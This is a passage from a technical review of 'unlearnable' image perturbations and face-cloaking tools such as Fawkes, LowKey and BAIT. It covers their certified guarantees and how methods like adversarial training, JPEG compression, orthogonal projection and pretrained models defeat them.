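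This matters most for large language models, which generate text a fragment at a time. The experiments above all used classifiers instead, which pick one label from a fixed list. Dividing a language model's training text among 250 models would leave each with 0.4 per cent of it, and all 250 would have to run for every answer. Starting them all from one pretrained model would be practical, but the guarantee would then not cover the pretraining text, which contains most of the unvetted material. To protect inputs, an operator could randomly delete or replace words instead of adding noise to pixels, and the certificate would then cover a limited number of changed words. That suits attacks that swap a few words in somebody else's text better than attacks in which the attacker writes the whole message.

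### What a data owner can prove

The trainer chooses a learning method after the data owner has published the data, so the owner's guarantee would have to cover new learning algorithms.

A useful bound for every conceivable learner seems impossible. Protected pictures must stay recognisable to people, so a person who had never seen a cat or a dog could still learn the difference from protected, labelled photographs, and so could a program that processed pictures as people do. Any proof that protected data teaches a model almost nothing must exclude such learners, and its usefulness depends on which other learners it excludes.

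In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) describe their guarantee as the first of its kind. They apply smoothing to a model's parameters instead of its inputs. The data owner trains a surrogate model on her protected pictures, makes 1,000 variants by adding bell-curve noise to its parameters, and measures each variant's accuracy on unprotected pictures.

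The certificate concerns models whose parameters can be written as θ + v + noise. Here θ stands for the surrogate's parameters, v is any shift of length η or less, and the noise has standard deviation σ. With probability at least q, such a model is no more accurate than the variant at the quantile

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

when the 1,000 variants are ranked from worst to best. Wang, Xue and colleagues set q to 0.9. With σ at 0.8 and η at 1, q̄ is Φ(1.28 + 1.25), or 0.994, which points to about the sixth-best variant, and an allowance for sampling error moves the bound a little higher. For CIFAR-10 it came out at about 14 per cent, when guessing among the ten categories would score 10.

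The formula does not solve the problem of retroactive training, although it does not depend on the training method. It covers only nine in ten random draws of parameters, and a trainer searches for good parameters instead of drawing them at random.

The difference is enormous in a model of this size. The surrogate has about 11 million parameters, so adding noise of 0.8 to each typically produces a variant about 2,650 units away (0.8 times the square root of 11 million). There are so many possible directions that a random move almost never goes far in the few that would restore accuracy, while a deliberate move in the right direction can be very short. Wang, Xue and colleagues show this themselves. They trained a model on the protected pictures in the usual way, then fine-tuned it on a fifth of the original, unprotected training set. Its accuracy rose from about 12 to 72 per cent, with most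 of the gain coming before its parameters had moved more than a distance of 1.

That test is somewhat unfair to the data owner, because a trainer with 10,000 clean, labelled pictures hardly needs hers. The same paper's tests of other training methods are more informative because they use no clean pictures. MixUp blends pairs of pictures, CutOut blanks out patches and Fast AutoAugment applies automatically chosen distortions. Adversarial training trains the model on pictures perturbed to raise its loss.

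| Training method | Accuracy after training on protected CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6% | 94.9% |
| CutOut | 12.1% | 95.2% |
| MixUp | 24.7% | 95.2% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 35.3% | 95.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Three of the five results are above the certified 14 per cent, and the protection made no difference against adversarial training, a method from well before 2024. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the models in the table are not random draws. Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces models within the certified region, because the parameters of ten separately trained models had a spread of only about 0.01. This similarity does not prove that the guarantee holds for trained models, because the guarantee covers most random draws in the region and allows for exceptions that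 a training method might find.

"Provably" is accurate for the bound as stated, but a reader of the title would probably expect the bound to cover people who train models. A trainer who fine-tunes a pretrained model can also keep its first layers fixed, and this alone can defeat uncertified protections. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, report that fixing these layers raised accuracy on one kind of unlearnable example from 14 to 79 per cent.

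The certified protection also suits a large institution better than an individual. It works only if most of the training set is protected, and the experiments added the same perturbation to every picture in a category. Computing the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took about 40 hours on a graphics processor, and certifying them took another hour. For a hundred categories of ImageNet, certification alone took 26 hours. A small trial on text used sentences labelled as positive or negative and an LSTM, a type of network that predates today's large language models. It produced a bound of 61 per cent, on a task where guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time.

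Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, a different group from the survey's Zhang and colleagues, try to avoid assumptions about the learner altogether. They work with the Bayes error, the share of mistakes that even a perfect classifier would make because the inputs themselves are ambiguous:

Bayes error = average over inputs x of (1 − the probability of the likeliest label given x).

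If 80 per cent of the pictures with a certain appearance show cats and 20 per cent show dogs, no present or future algorithm can do better than always answering "cat", which is wrong a fifth of the time.

The method estimates the Bayes error from each picture's neighbours. For every picture, a program averages the labels of the others, giving more weight to similar pictures, and records the share held by the most common label. It then changes the pictures in small steps, by up to 8/255 per value, so that the categories overlap more. The central theorem guarantees that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error will not be lower at the end than at the start, but it does not guarantee any particular increase. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from about 6 to 25 per cent.

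Even a large guaranteed increase in Bayes error would leave two gaps. First, the Bayes error of the protected pictures limits how well a model can label more protected pictures, but a trainer wants the model to label clean ones, whose Bayes error has not changed. Second, the program measures similarity using one known network, a ResNet-18 in the experiments, which summarises each picture as a list of numbers. A network that extracts other features may easily distinguish two pictures that this one places close together, so the protection still depends on which learner the trainer uses.

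Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the collection grows, but the required size grows exponentially with the number of values describing each picture. One term in their error bound shrinks like 1/√(nσ^d), where n is the number of pictures, d the number of values and σ now the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 0.5 and d is 100, n must exceed 10³⁰ before that term drops below 1, ignoring constants.

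The theorem is therefore a weak, untested guarantee about future learners, but the perturbations did well in one realistic test. Trainers usually have a mixture of protected and clean files, and the original unlearnable examples fail on such mixtures. A model trained on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 scored 91.2 per cent. Adding the other half, protected with the original method, raised the score to 92.5 per cent, so the protected pictures still helped the trainer. When the Bayes-error perturbations were used instead, the score fell to 69.7 per cent. A trainer who noticed this would do better to discard the protected half, which is what its owner wants, but few data owners supply half of a training set.

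When all the pictures were protected, ordinary training reached 28 per cent accuracy and adversarial training 74.5. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call the adversarially trained model largely unusable because its accuracy is more than 20 points below that of ordinary training on clean pictures. However, adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, to 85 per cent in tests by Wang, Xue and colleagues. If the two set-ups are comparable, the protection accounts for only about ten points of the loss.

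## Old face-photo protections tested on newer recognition models

Without a proof that covers later learning methods, data owners have to judge by how old protections have fared against newer models. The evidence is unusually clear for face photographs. Two teams released free tools to protect them, Fawkes in 2020 and LowKey in 2021, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then tested both on a range of recognition models.

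### How Fawkes and LowKey work

A large face recogniser usually relies on a feature extractor, a network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Developers train the extractor on a huge collection of faces until photographs of the same person produce similar vectors and photographs of different people do not. The trainer can then add people without training the network again, by running it on scraped photographs and storing each vector with a name. Given a new photograph, the recogniser computes its vector and returns the name stored with the nearest one, which is called nearest-neighbour matching.

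Suppose, to simplify, that each photo's vector is a single number. A woman's ordinary photos have values of about 20, and those of a stranger, Ben, about 30. She alters her photos before posting them so that their values are about 80, and the trainer stores those values under her name. A security camera later takes a picture of her with a value of 21. The nearest stored value is Ben's 30, so the recogniser returns his name.

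Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, produce this shift by imitating somebody else's features. Their program searches a public collection for a person whose features are very different from the user's. For each of her photographs x, it takes a photograph t of that person and looks for a perturbation δ that makes

‖e(x + δ) − e(t)‖

as small as possible while the visible change stays below a limit. Here e is the surrogate extractor, and the double bars stand for the distance between two vectors. The person in t does not have to be in the trainer's database, because the wrong match goes to whoever is nearest the user's real features. But the database does need enough other people in it. In one test, Fawkes protected users 68 per cent of the time when the recogniser knew only two people, and over 99 per cent of the time when it knew more than six.

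LowKey has no target person and simply pushes the photograph away from the user's own features. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, compute the protected version x′ against four surrogate extractors at once by maximising

average over i of ½ (‖eᵢ(x) − eᵢ(x′)‖² + ‖eᵢ(x) − eᵢ(blur(x′))‖²) − α × (visible difference between x and x′).

The blurred term accounts for trainers who might smooth the pictures to remove fine noise. α sets how heavily the program penalises visible damage. The program also detects, crops and resizes the face before computing its features, as commercial systems do.

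The protection transferred to other extractors much better with four surrogates than with one. When Cherepanova and colleagues used only one, some other extractors still ranked the right person among their 50 nearest matches in up to 53 per cent of trials. With all four, no extractor did so in more than 5.5 per cent of trials, including four extractors outside the set. But those four were similar to the surrogates, because the same team had trained all eight on the same photographs with the same two training methods. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the protection works against other kinds of recogniser.

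### The makers' own tests

Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. They uploaded 50 protected photographs of one co-author to each service and then tested it on 32 unprotected ones. When they computed the perturbations on an ordinary surrogate model, Microsoft's service failed to recognise the co-author in any test photograph, Amazon's missed 34 per cent and Face++ missed none. After they made the surrogate more robust through adversarial training, all three services missed all 32.

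That impressive result concerns one face. Cherepanova and colleagues ran a larger test on FaceScrub, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, protecting 100 of its 530 people. In the Amazon test, they also added a million photographs of other people to the database. The table gives the share of unprotected test photographs that each service recognised.

| Protection on the uploaded photographs | Amazon, first match | Amazon, among 50 nearest | Microsoft, first match |
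|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The middle column is the most relevant to police work, where an officer may go through a list of candidates. On that measure, Fawkes made almost no difference, even against a service of its own time. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing tool, but they used the Fawkes team's code, and the independent tests in 2021 also found that the early version's protection carried over poorly to other models.

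LowKey's advantage came with visible changes to the photos. Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that it puts spots on the skin and changes its texture, while Fawkes can leave marks resembling a moustache or lines on the nose. When they made LowKey's changes slightly less visible, the rate at which Amazon's system included the right person among its 50 nearest matches rose from 2.4 to 17.2 per cent.

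### The 2021 tests

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used FaceScrub. The trainer received 70 per cent of each person's photographs, and the rest served as test photographs. The recogniser used nearest-neighbour matching with a fixed extractor. In each run, the researchers protected all of one celebrity's training photographs at the strongest setting and none of the other 529 celebrities' photographs. They did this for 20 celebrities and averaged the error rate, the share of the protected celebrity's clean test photographs that the recogniser misidentified.

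The tests began with WebFace, the extractor that the original release, Fawkes 0.3, used as its surrogate. On WebFace, Fawkes 0.3, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey produced error rates of 55 to 77 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected users. The tests then moved on to other extractors, none of which had been trained with these tools in mind.

| Tool and release date | Surrogates | FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace | MagFace (March 2021) | Fine-tuned CLIP |
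|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| LowKey (January 2021) | Four extractors | Worked | Worked | Failed, with 16% error |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Celeb1M | Worked | Failed | Failed |

Fawkes 1.0 caused an error rate of 100 per cent on its own surrogate model. The rate was 6 per cent when half of a person's photographs carried the version 0.3 perturbation and half carried the new one, so the update did not help people who had already posted photographs protected with the older version.

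The simplified example shows why. If the old perturbation has no effect on the new extractor, half of the woman's stored photographs come out at about 20, where her real features are. A camera picture at 21 then matches one of them, however many others are at 80. A single unprotected photograph can have the same effect, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one was enough to reduce protection sharply.

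Shan and colleagues had measured a more gradual loss, with protection falling below 39 per cent once more than 15 per cent of a user's photographs were unprotected. They had assumed a different kind of recogniser, which adds a small classifier to the extractor and trains it on the stored photographs. The tools work better against this kind. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested it with WebFace, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused error rates of at least 93 per cent when only the classifier was trainable, compared with 73 to 77 per cent under nearest-neighbour matching. The researchers consider matching more typical of large systems, which may not have a fixed list of people to recognise.

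### Training against a fixed perturbation

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the adaptive trainer by running many photographs of 265 FaceScrub celebrities through Fawkes and LowKey, then fine-tuning WebFace to give the protected and unprotected versions the same name. They tested the result on people outside that group. Protected users were no harder to recognise than the average user, and the error rate was 5 to 8 per cent for everybody, according to the ICLR Blogposts commentary. The same extractor also resisted the tools on PubFig, a celebrity collection not used in its training.

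This took only 500 training steps, with 32 pictures in each. Ordinary adversarial training is much harder because the perturbation changes with the model. It looks for parameters θ that minimise

average of max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where y is the correct name. Whenever θ changes, the most damaging δ changes too, so the program has to search for it again. With a published photograph, the trainer only has to minimise

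average of L(f_θ(x + δ₀), y),

where δ₀ is the perturbation the tool computed once. That is ordinary training with some extra pictures. The resulting model may still be easy to fool with a new perturbation, but the photographs in the trainer's collection contain only the old one.

The trainer knows the δ₀ that the same tool adds to other people's photographs but not the δ₀ in a particular woman's, so the method depends on the tool leaving similar patterns on different faces. The researchers started with a version of WebFace that the Fawkes team had already adversarially trained on other photographs, so the 500 steps do not account for all of its robustness.

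Fawkes and LowKey leave recognisable patterns in the photographs they protect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on photographs of 25 people and tested it on photographs of 20 others. For both tools at full strength, it found 99.8 per cent of the protected photographs (recall), and 99.8 per cent of the photographs it flagged were protected (precision). A detector trained on Fawkes worked almost as well on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey found only 44 per cent of Fawkes photographs.

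A trainer can use such a detector to discard protected photographs and keep any clean ones. The researchers also worry that the police might take an interest in people who use these tools. The precision figure would be misleading for that purpose, because half of the test photographs were protected and the real proportion online is surely far lower. If it were one in a thousand, the same detector would find 998 of the 1,000 protected photographs in a collection of a million, but it would also flag about 2,000 ordinary ones, so two out of three flagged photographs would be false alarms. A trainer would lose only a few usable pictures to these errors, but they would be serious for somebody wrongly suspected of hiding.

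### Ageing or poor transfer

The release dates complicate Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument that the failures on MagFace and CLIP show that protections expire when better recognisers arrive. Fawkes 0.3 failed on extractors older than the tool, so it had transferred badly from the start. Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after MagFace, which defeated it. Its surrogate was already out of date, so users would have been unprotected against MagFace from the day of release.

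LowKey worked on every dedicated face extractor in the tests, including MagFace, which came out two months after LowKey. It failed only on CLIP, a general OpenAI model trained on pictures paired with text. On FaceScrub photographs, the original CLIP had an error rate of 17 per cent without LowKey and 29 per cent with it. Fine-tuning CLIP on faces cut the error rate without LowKey to below 5 per cent, but removed most of the model's resistance to LowKey. The researchers recovered much of that resistance with another team's method, which averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models. With 60 per cent of the weight on the fine-tuned model, the error rate was 8 per cent without LowKey and 16 per cent with it.

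LowKey failed against the robust model, which could recognise 84 per cent of the protected people's test photographs. But a trainer who had never heard of LowKey might well have seen no reason to go beyond plain fine-tuning, which was more accurate on clean photographs and would have left the protection largely intact. Using CLIP only as a backup to MagFace would have avoided the loss of accuracy, since the researchers found this combination at least as accurate on clean photographs as MagFace alone.

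The ImageNet experiment, which tested perturbations from 2015 on models published up to late 2020, is better evidence of ageing because the gap is years rather than months. It allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, twice the common limit. The results look less dramatic if only a model's first guess counts:

| Model | First guess right, clean pictures | First guess right, perturbed pictures |
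|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (December 2015) | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 (July 2017) | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 (May 2018) | 85% | 49% |
| ViT-16 (October 2020) | 83% | 57% |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the perturbations as near-ineffective on the later models. That is roughly true if a model is allowed five guesses, but the best model in the table still lost 26 points of accuracy on its first guess. This loss would give little protection to a data owner who hoped to stay unrecognised, since the model was still right more often than not. The models' resistance to the perturbations also grew much faster than their ordinary accuracy, which rose by only seven points between the first model and the last.

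### How the makers responded

Shan and colleagues, who developed Fawkes, wrote in 2020 that recognition services would improve and that protections would evolve with them. In 2021 the University of Chicago reported that people had downloaded Fawkes half a million times, and described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between its developers and Microsoft's recognition service. Ben Zhao, a Fawkes developer, told the university's computer science news service that he expected countermeasures in the short term but a significant role for such tools in the long term.

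Wenger, Shan and colleagues take a very different view in their later survey of the field, *SoK*. They cite the 2021 tests and conclude that no existing tool gives strong protection against recognisers that keep improving. They accept that a trainer who holds a protected photograph can attack it any number of times and needs to succeed only once, and that modern systems can identify a person from a single clean picture. They still think corrupting the stored reference photographs is promising, if a tool could do so consistently for all of a person's pictures. They suggest that social media platforms could protect photographs better than individuals can, because a platform can also alter pictures that a user's friends have posted and can limit scraping.

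Cherepanova and colleagues had been more cautious, warning in their 2021 paper that LowKey does not always work, that "specially engineered robust systems" may get around it, and that users should remain careful about what they post. The adaptive training experiment confirmed that warning. It did not contradict their results on Amazon's and Microsoft's services, which had made no known attempt to resist LowKey.

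### Limits of the 2021 design

The 2021 tests made recognition easier in some ways than it would be in practice. They used FaceScrub, a curated collection of correctly named celebrity photographs, which gave the trainer about 66 photographs per person. Scraped collections contain wrong names and blurry pictures, and many people have only a few photographs online. Only one person used protection in each run, so the results do not show what would happen if much of the population did. The tests also used published extractors rather than commercial services.

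Other features of the test favoured the data owner. The recogniser succeeded only if its top match was the right person, though a list of 50 candidates might be enough for the police. The photographs were also already cropped and aligned, so the tools did not have to withstand unknown processing. LowKey's results suggest that this matters. When Cherepanova and colleagues protected full-size photographs of ten people at the strongest setting, Amazon's service still placed the right person among its 50 nearest matches 32.5 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 11 per cent when the service had only five stored photographs per person instead of about 17, so such a tool may better protect people who rarely post photographs.

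These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they do not change the conclusion that the old tools fail. Mislabelled photographs or a larger crowd would raise the error rate for unprotected people too, and neither would make a perturbation effective against an extractor that is unaffected by it.

### Newer protections and multimodal models

Developers have continued to work on the same idea. *SoK* listed 30 tools against face recognition, of which only 12 had been tested on at least one real recognition system. A more recent tool, FaceCloak, from *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), aims to reduce the computation needed for protection. Most earlier methods run a long optimisation or a large generative model for every photograph. FaceCloak's developers compared it with 29 earlier methods on ten recognition models and three collections of faces.

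Testing on ten models is much broader than the testing Fawkes had in 2020, and it should expose a tool that works only on its own surrogate model. The strength of the evidence depends on how different the ten models are, since LowKey also did well on eight extractors before it failed on CLIP. The test also covers only models that existed when the developers ran it.

Multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, are a particular reason for caution. CLIP had no special training in face recognition, yet it named most of the celebrities in FaceScrub, with or without LowKey. Trainers are therefore not restricted to the dedicated face recognisers on which developers usually test their tools. CLIP is an early and fairly small multimodal model, so its results are a poor guide to exactly how current ones would perform. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that CLIP can be fooled and that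 a new tool could target it, though this would help only with photographs not yet posted.

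## Unlearnable images tested under new ways of training

Fawkes and LowKey corrupt the photographs that a trained face recogniser stores for comparison. Unlearnable examples are meant to spoil the training itself, so a different training method can defeat them. Researchers have been finding such methods since 2021, mostly in experiments on CIFAR-10, and have revised the protections in response.

### Error-minimising noise

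An adversarial example raises a model's loss on a picture. The method in *Unlearnable Examples* does the opposite and brings the loss close to zero, so that the picture hardly changes the model during training. To compute this error-minimising noise, a program solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with |δ| ≤ ε.

θ stands for the surrogate's parameters and y for the correct label, and ε is the usual 8/255. Both minimisations lower the same loss, one by adjusting the surrogate and the other by adjusting the noise. Each picture can have its own noise, or all the pictures in a category can share one pattern.

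The shared version is easier to follow. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of birds, and a data owner who wants to protect them proceeds as follows:

1. The surrogate trains for ten steps on pictures that carry their current noise.
2. With the surrogate's parameters fixed, the program goes through a sample of the birds. For each one, it shifts every value of the bird noise by 0.8 of a step on the 0–255 scale, in whichever direction makes the surrogate more confident that the picture shows a bird. It cuts back any value that exceeds 8 steps.
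3. The program alternates between the two until the surrogate mislabels fewer than 10 per cent of the protected pictures.
4. The data owner adds the finished pattern to all 5,000 birds and publishes them with their correct labels.

Wings and beaks look different in every picture, but the noise is always the same, so a new model learns the noise first. Its loss on the bird pictures falls almost to zero before it has learned much about what birds look like. Researchers call a pattern like this noise a shortcut. New photographs of birds lack the noise, so the model has little to recognise them by.

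When the researchers protected only the birds, the trained model misclassified almost every clean test picture of a bird but did about as well as before on the other nine categories. Protecting all ten categories cut accuracy from 95 per cent to 16 with shared noise and 20 with individual noise. Noise computed on one network also reduced the accuracy of three others, to between 13 and 29 per cent.

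Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, looked at how simple these shortcuts are. They subtracted the clean pictures from the protected ones and gave only the remaining noise to a linear classifier, which just computes weighted sums of pixel values. It labelled all the error-minimising noise correctly, while the same kind of classifier labelled only 54 per cent of the clean pictures correctly.

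### Countermeasures and repairs from 2021 to 2023

The 2021 researchers already knew that adversarial training defeats their noise. If the trainer allows changes as large as the data owner's noise, one of those changes cancels it exactly, so a model cannot keep its loss low by relying on the noise. Adversarial training on the protected pictures reached 85 per cent accuracy. Tripling the noise limit to 24/255, while the trainer's limit stayed at 8/255, reduced accuracy only to 79 per cent and made the noise much easier to see.

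*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) proposed a repair that anticipates the trainer's perturbation, here called δ′:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [min over δ of max over δ′ of L(f_θ(x + δ + δ′), y)].

The program now searches for noise that keeps the loss low even under the most damaging δ′. A year later, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that changing the settings of adversarial training was enough for a model to learn from images protected with this noise too.

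Trainers soon had options that needed less computation than adversarial training. In 2023 Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed compressing the pictures before training. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which contains much of the noise, and converting pictures to greyscale removes noise that depends on colour differences. Wang, Ni and colleagues note that how well such processing works varies greatly with the type of noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, measured the effect of JPEG on a pretrained model, which already resists the noise to some extent. At a quality setting of 10 out of 100, accuracy on pictures with error-minimising noise rose from 62 to 74 per cent, the same as on clean pictures compressed at that setting.

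Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then used the simplicity of the shortcut against it. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 directions. Their method, orthogonal projection, first trains a linear classifier on the protected pictures. With shared noise, the classifier's ten sets of weights, one per category, mostly pick out the noise. The program then subtracts from each picture whatever lies along those ten directions,

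x_clean = x − QQᵀx,

where the columns of Q are the ten directions, adjusted to be at right angles to each other. The other 3,062 directions remain untouched, and the trainer can train a normal model on the result. The researchers report that this often worked better than adversarial training on shared noise, at a fraction of the cost. But neither method restored the accuracy of training on clean pictures, and the researchers knew of none that did.

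A trainer can also use a linear classifier to check whether somebody has protected a data set. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that linear networks fit only 47 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 32 per cent of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories. A much better fit suggests that the pictures are protected, and the trainer can then use one of the countermeasures or discard them.

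Autoregressive noise, which fills a picture with patterns computed from neighbouring pixels, does not have this weakness. A linear classifier labels it with 40 per cent accuracy, lower than for clean pictures, so projection has little to remove. But Wang, Ni and colleagues later defeated this noise by keeping the first layers of a pretrained model fixed. Resisting projection therefore did not mean it would resist other countermeasures.

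A model with low accuracy may still have learned a good deal from protected pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues replaced the last layer of models trained on such pictures and trained only the new layer, using 5,000 clean pictures. An untrained network treated the same way reached 36 per cent accuracy. Models trained on one type of adversarial poison reached up to 70 per cent, so their earlier layers had learned useful features. Error-minimising noise protected the data much better, as models trained on it reached only 40 per cent with individual noise and 34 per cent with shared noise.

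### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these tests used models trained from random parameters, although most trainers would fine-tune a pretrained one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-18, a common image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Protection | Random starting parameters | ImageNet-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
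| None | 94.95% | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising noise (2021) | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising noise (2022) | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples (2023) | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game unlearnable examples (2024) | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT (2026) | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The figure for a model trained from random parameters on unprotected images comes from *Unlearnable Examples*. The transferable examples had been among the most effective against a new model, but they lowered the pretrained model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The game-based noise remained effective on this network but not on a larger one, ResNet-50, which reached 71 per cent accuracy.

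A pretrained model already has features for fur, wheels and wings, so it can connect them with the labels before it learns to rely on the noise. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones in stages, and accuracy on protected pictures fell as they replaced more. The pretrained model's parameters also changed about as much on protected pictures as on clean ones, whereas those of a model without pretraining hardly changed once it had learned to use the noise as a shortcut.

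The trainer in this experiment was not especially good. Even on clean pictures, fine-tuning reached only 84 per cent accuracy, while Wang, Ni and colleagues got between 91 and 95 per cent from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with some layers fixed. A better trainer might therefore also reach higher accuracy with the protected pictures.

### How BAIT overrides pretraining

Li and colleagues designed BAIT to produce noise that outweighs what a pretrained model already knows. It uses one pattern per category and optimises it on two levels. With i for a picture's true category and j for a wrong one, the program chooses the noise δ to minimise

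the average of L(f_θ*(xⁱ + δʲ), yʲ),

where θ* are the parameters that minimise the average of L(f_θ(xⁱ + δⁱ), yⁱ).

Suppose the picture shows a bird and the wrong category is "truck". On the inner level, a copy of the pretrained surrogate trains for one step on the bird with bird noise and the label "bird", as the trainer eventually will. On the outer level, the program puts truck noise on the same bird and adjusts the noise until the updated copy is more likely to classify the picture as "truck". It repeats this with other pictures and categories.

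If adding noise to an image of a bird makes a pretrained model classify it as a truck, the noise must outweigh everything the model has learned about birds. The data owner then adds this noise to correctly labelled images of trucks. When the model trains on these images, it relies on the noise because it is such strong evidence for "truck", and learns little from the trucks themselves.

The program starts with the wrong category that the surrogate scores as most likely, moves on to random ones and ends with the least likely. The trained model scored 24 per cent after only the first stage and 14 per cent after all three. A pretrained surrogate alone was not enough. When Li and colleagues used the same surrogate with the 2021 and 2022 methods, the trained models scored 60 and 56 per cent.

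BAIT also did well on other networks. However, the main tests used the same pretrained network as surrogate and target, an advantage a real data owner could not count on. When the trainer instead started from a model pretrained on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 14 to 21 per cent. On protected CIFAR-100 pictures, the pretrained models scored between 21 and 28 per cent, less than half their scores on clean ones but far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

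### What could undo BAIT

Heavy JPEG compression removes most of BAIT's protection. BAIT kept accuracy below 21 per cent down to a quality setting of 30, but at 10 accuracy rose to 68 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for clean pictures at that setting. Li and colleagues discount this result because such heavy compression causes obvious blemishes, but a trainer who wants a working classifier would probably accept them.

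Li and colleagues also tested three ways of blending, cutting or blanking out parts of pictures, none of which raised accuracy above 21 per cent. They did not report tests of adversarial training, orthogonal projection or purification with a generative model. BAIT's noise stays within 8/255, so adversarial training that allows changes of that size could in principle cancel it, as with the 2021 noise. Projection might need less computation. BAIT adds only ten patterns to CIFAR-10, one per category, which together occupy at most ten of the 3,072 directions. Whether a linear classifier would find the right ten would need testing, but both methods were available years before BAIT.

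### Fixed layers and a different kind of pretraining

Wang, Ni and colleagues compared three ways of training a ResNet-18: from random parameters, from pretrained parameters with the first layers fixed, and from parameters pretrained with small classifiers attached to the early layers. These classifiers forced the early layers to extract features useful for recognising objects. They also designed a protection called Shallow Semantic Camouflage. It trains the surrogate so that its early layers process protected pictures much as a fixed pretrained model processes clean ones, and computes noise that works under that condition.

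The table shows accuracy after training on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. Both pretrained models had learned from CIFAR-100.

| Protection | Random starting parameters | Pretrained, first layers fixed | Pretrained with early classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 18% | 58% | 72% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17% | 52% | 56% |
| Shallow Semantic Camouflage | 12% | 38% | 47% |

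The researchers attribute the results to pretrained early layers reacting mainly to broad shapes and gradual changes of brightness, which carry most of the information in natural pictures. Protective noise contains proportionally more fine detail, so fixed early layers let little of the noise through. In the network's first two stages, the features of protected and clean pictures were more than 98 per cent similar, whereas in a model trained from scratch they diverged.

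When the researchers gave the early classifiers more weight during pretraining, accuracy rose to 55 per cent on images protected by their own method and 81 per cent on images protected by error-minimising noise. A trainer who used this pretraining for reasons unrelated to protected images would get the same benefit. The comparison does not include BAIT. Li and colleagues tested it separately by fixing one layer at a time, and describe it as remaining relatively effective.

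Matching the noise to a particular pretrained model had limited benefit. In the best case, noise computed on one set of ImageNet-pretrained parameters held accuracy to 28 per cent when the trainer started from the same parameters. When the trainer started from other pretrained parameters for the same network, accuracy was at least 45 per cent. A data owner would have to guess which parameters the trainer will use.

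### Pictures used for another task

A data owner also does not know what the trainer wants the pictures for. A model may have to outline objects or estimate their distance, as well as name what a picture shows. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, trained one model on four such tasks at once, using Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Several protections, including error-minimising noise, hardly affected its performance, even on scene classification, the sort of task they were made for. Noise computed for one task did little against models trained for others, and computing it from the summed losses of all the tasks did not solve the problem.

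Ye and colleagues suggest that the tasks pull the shared parameters in different directions, so no single shortcut lowers every loss. One pattern can stand for a label such as "bird", which applies to the whole picture. But depth estimation requires an answer for every pixel, and a pattern repeated across thousands of pictures cannot supply those answers.

Li and colleagues got a more mixed result when they used BAIT noise from CIFAR-10 on Pascal VOC, a dataset for outlining objects. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell from 81 to 40 per cent for aeroplanes and from 84 to 60 for birds, but rose from 36 to 49 for bicycles. Noise made for one task can therefore reduce a model's performance on another, but a data owner could not rely on this effect, and the damaged model still located most birds reasonably well.

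Ye and colleagues also propose a measure of protection that does not depend on test accuracy. They change each part of the model slightly and count the parts where this has a large effect on the loss. They then divide by the same count for a model trained on clean pictures. The result, the "unlearnable distance", is low when training has stalled. For error-minimising noise, it was 0.19 on a ResNet-18 but 1.57 on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. However, the measure is a doubtful guide to what a trainer can achieve. Adversarial training lowered it further, to 0.12, which would suggest stronger protection, but this kind of training is known to recover most of the accuracy.

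### When only some pictures carry the noise

The headline results are for training sets in which every picture is protected. Li and colleagues also protected only part of CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-18 on the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained it on the unprotected pictures alone.

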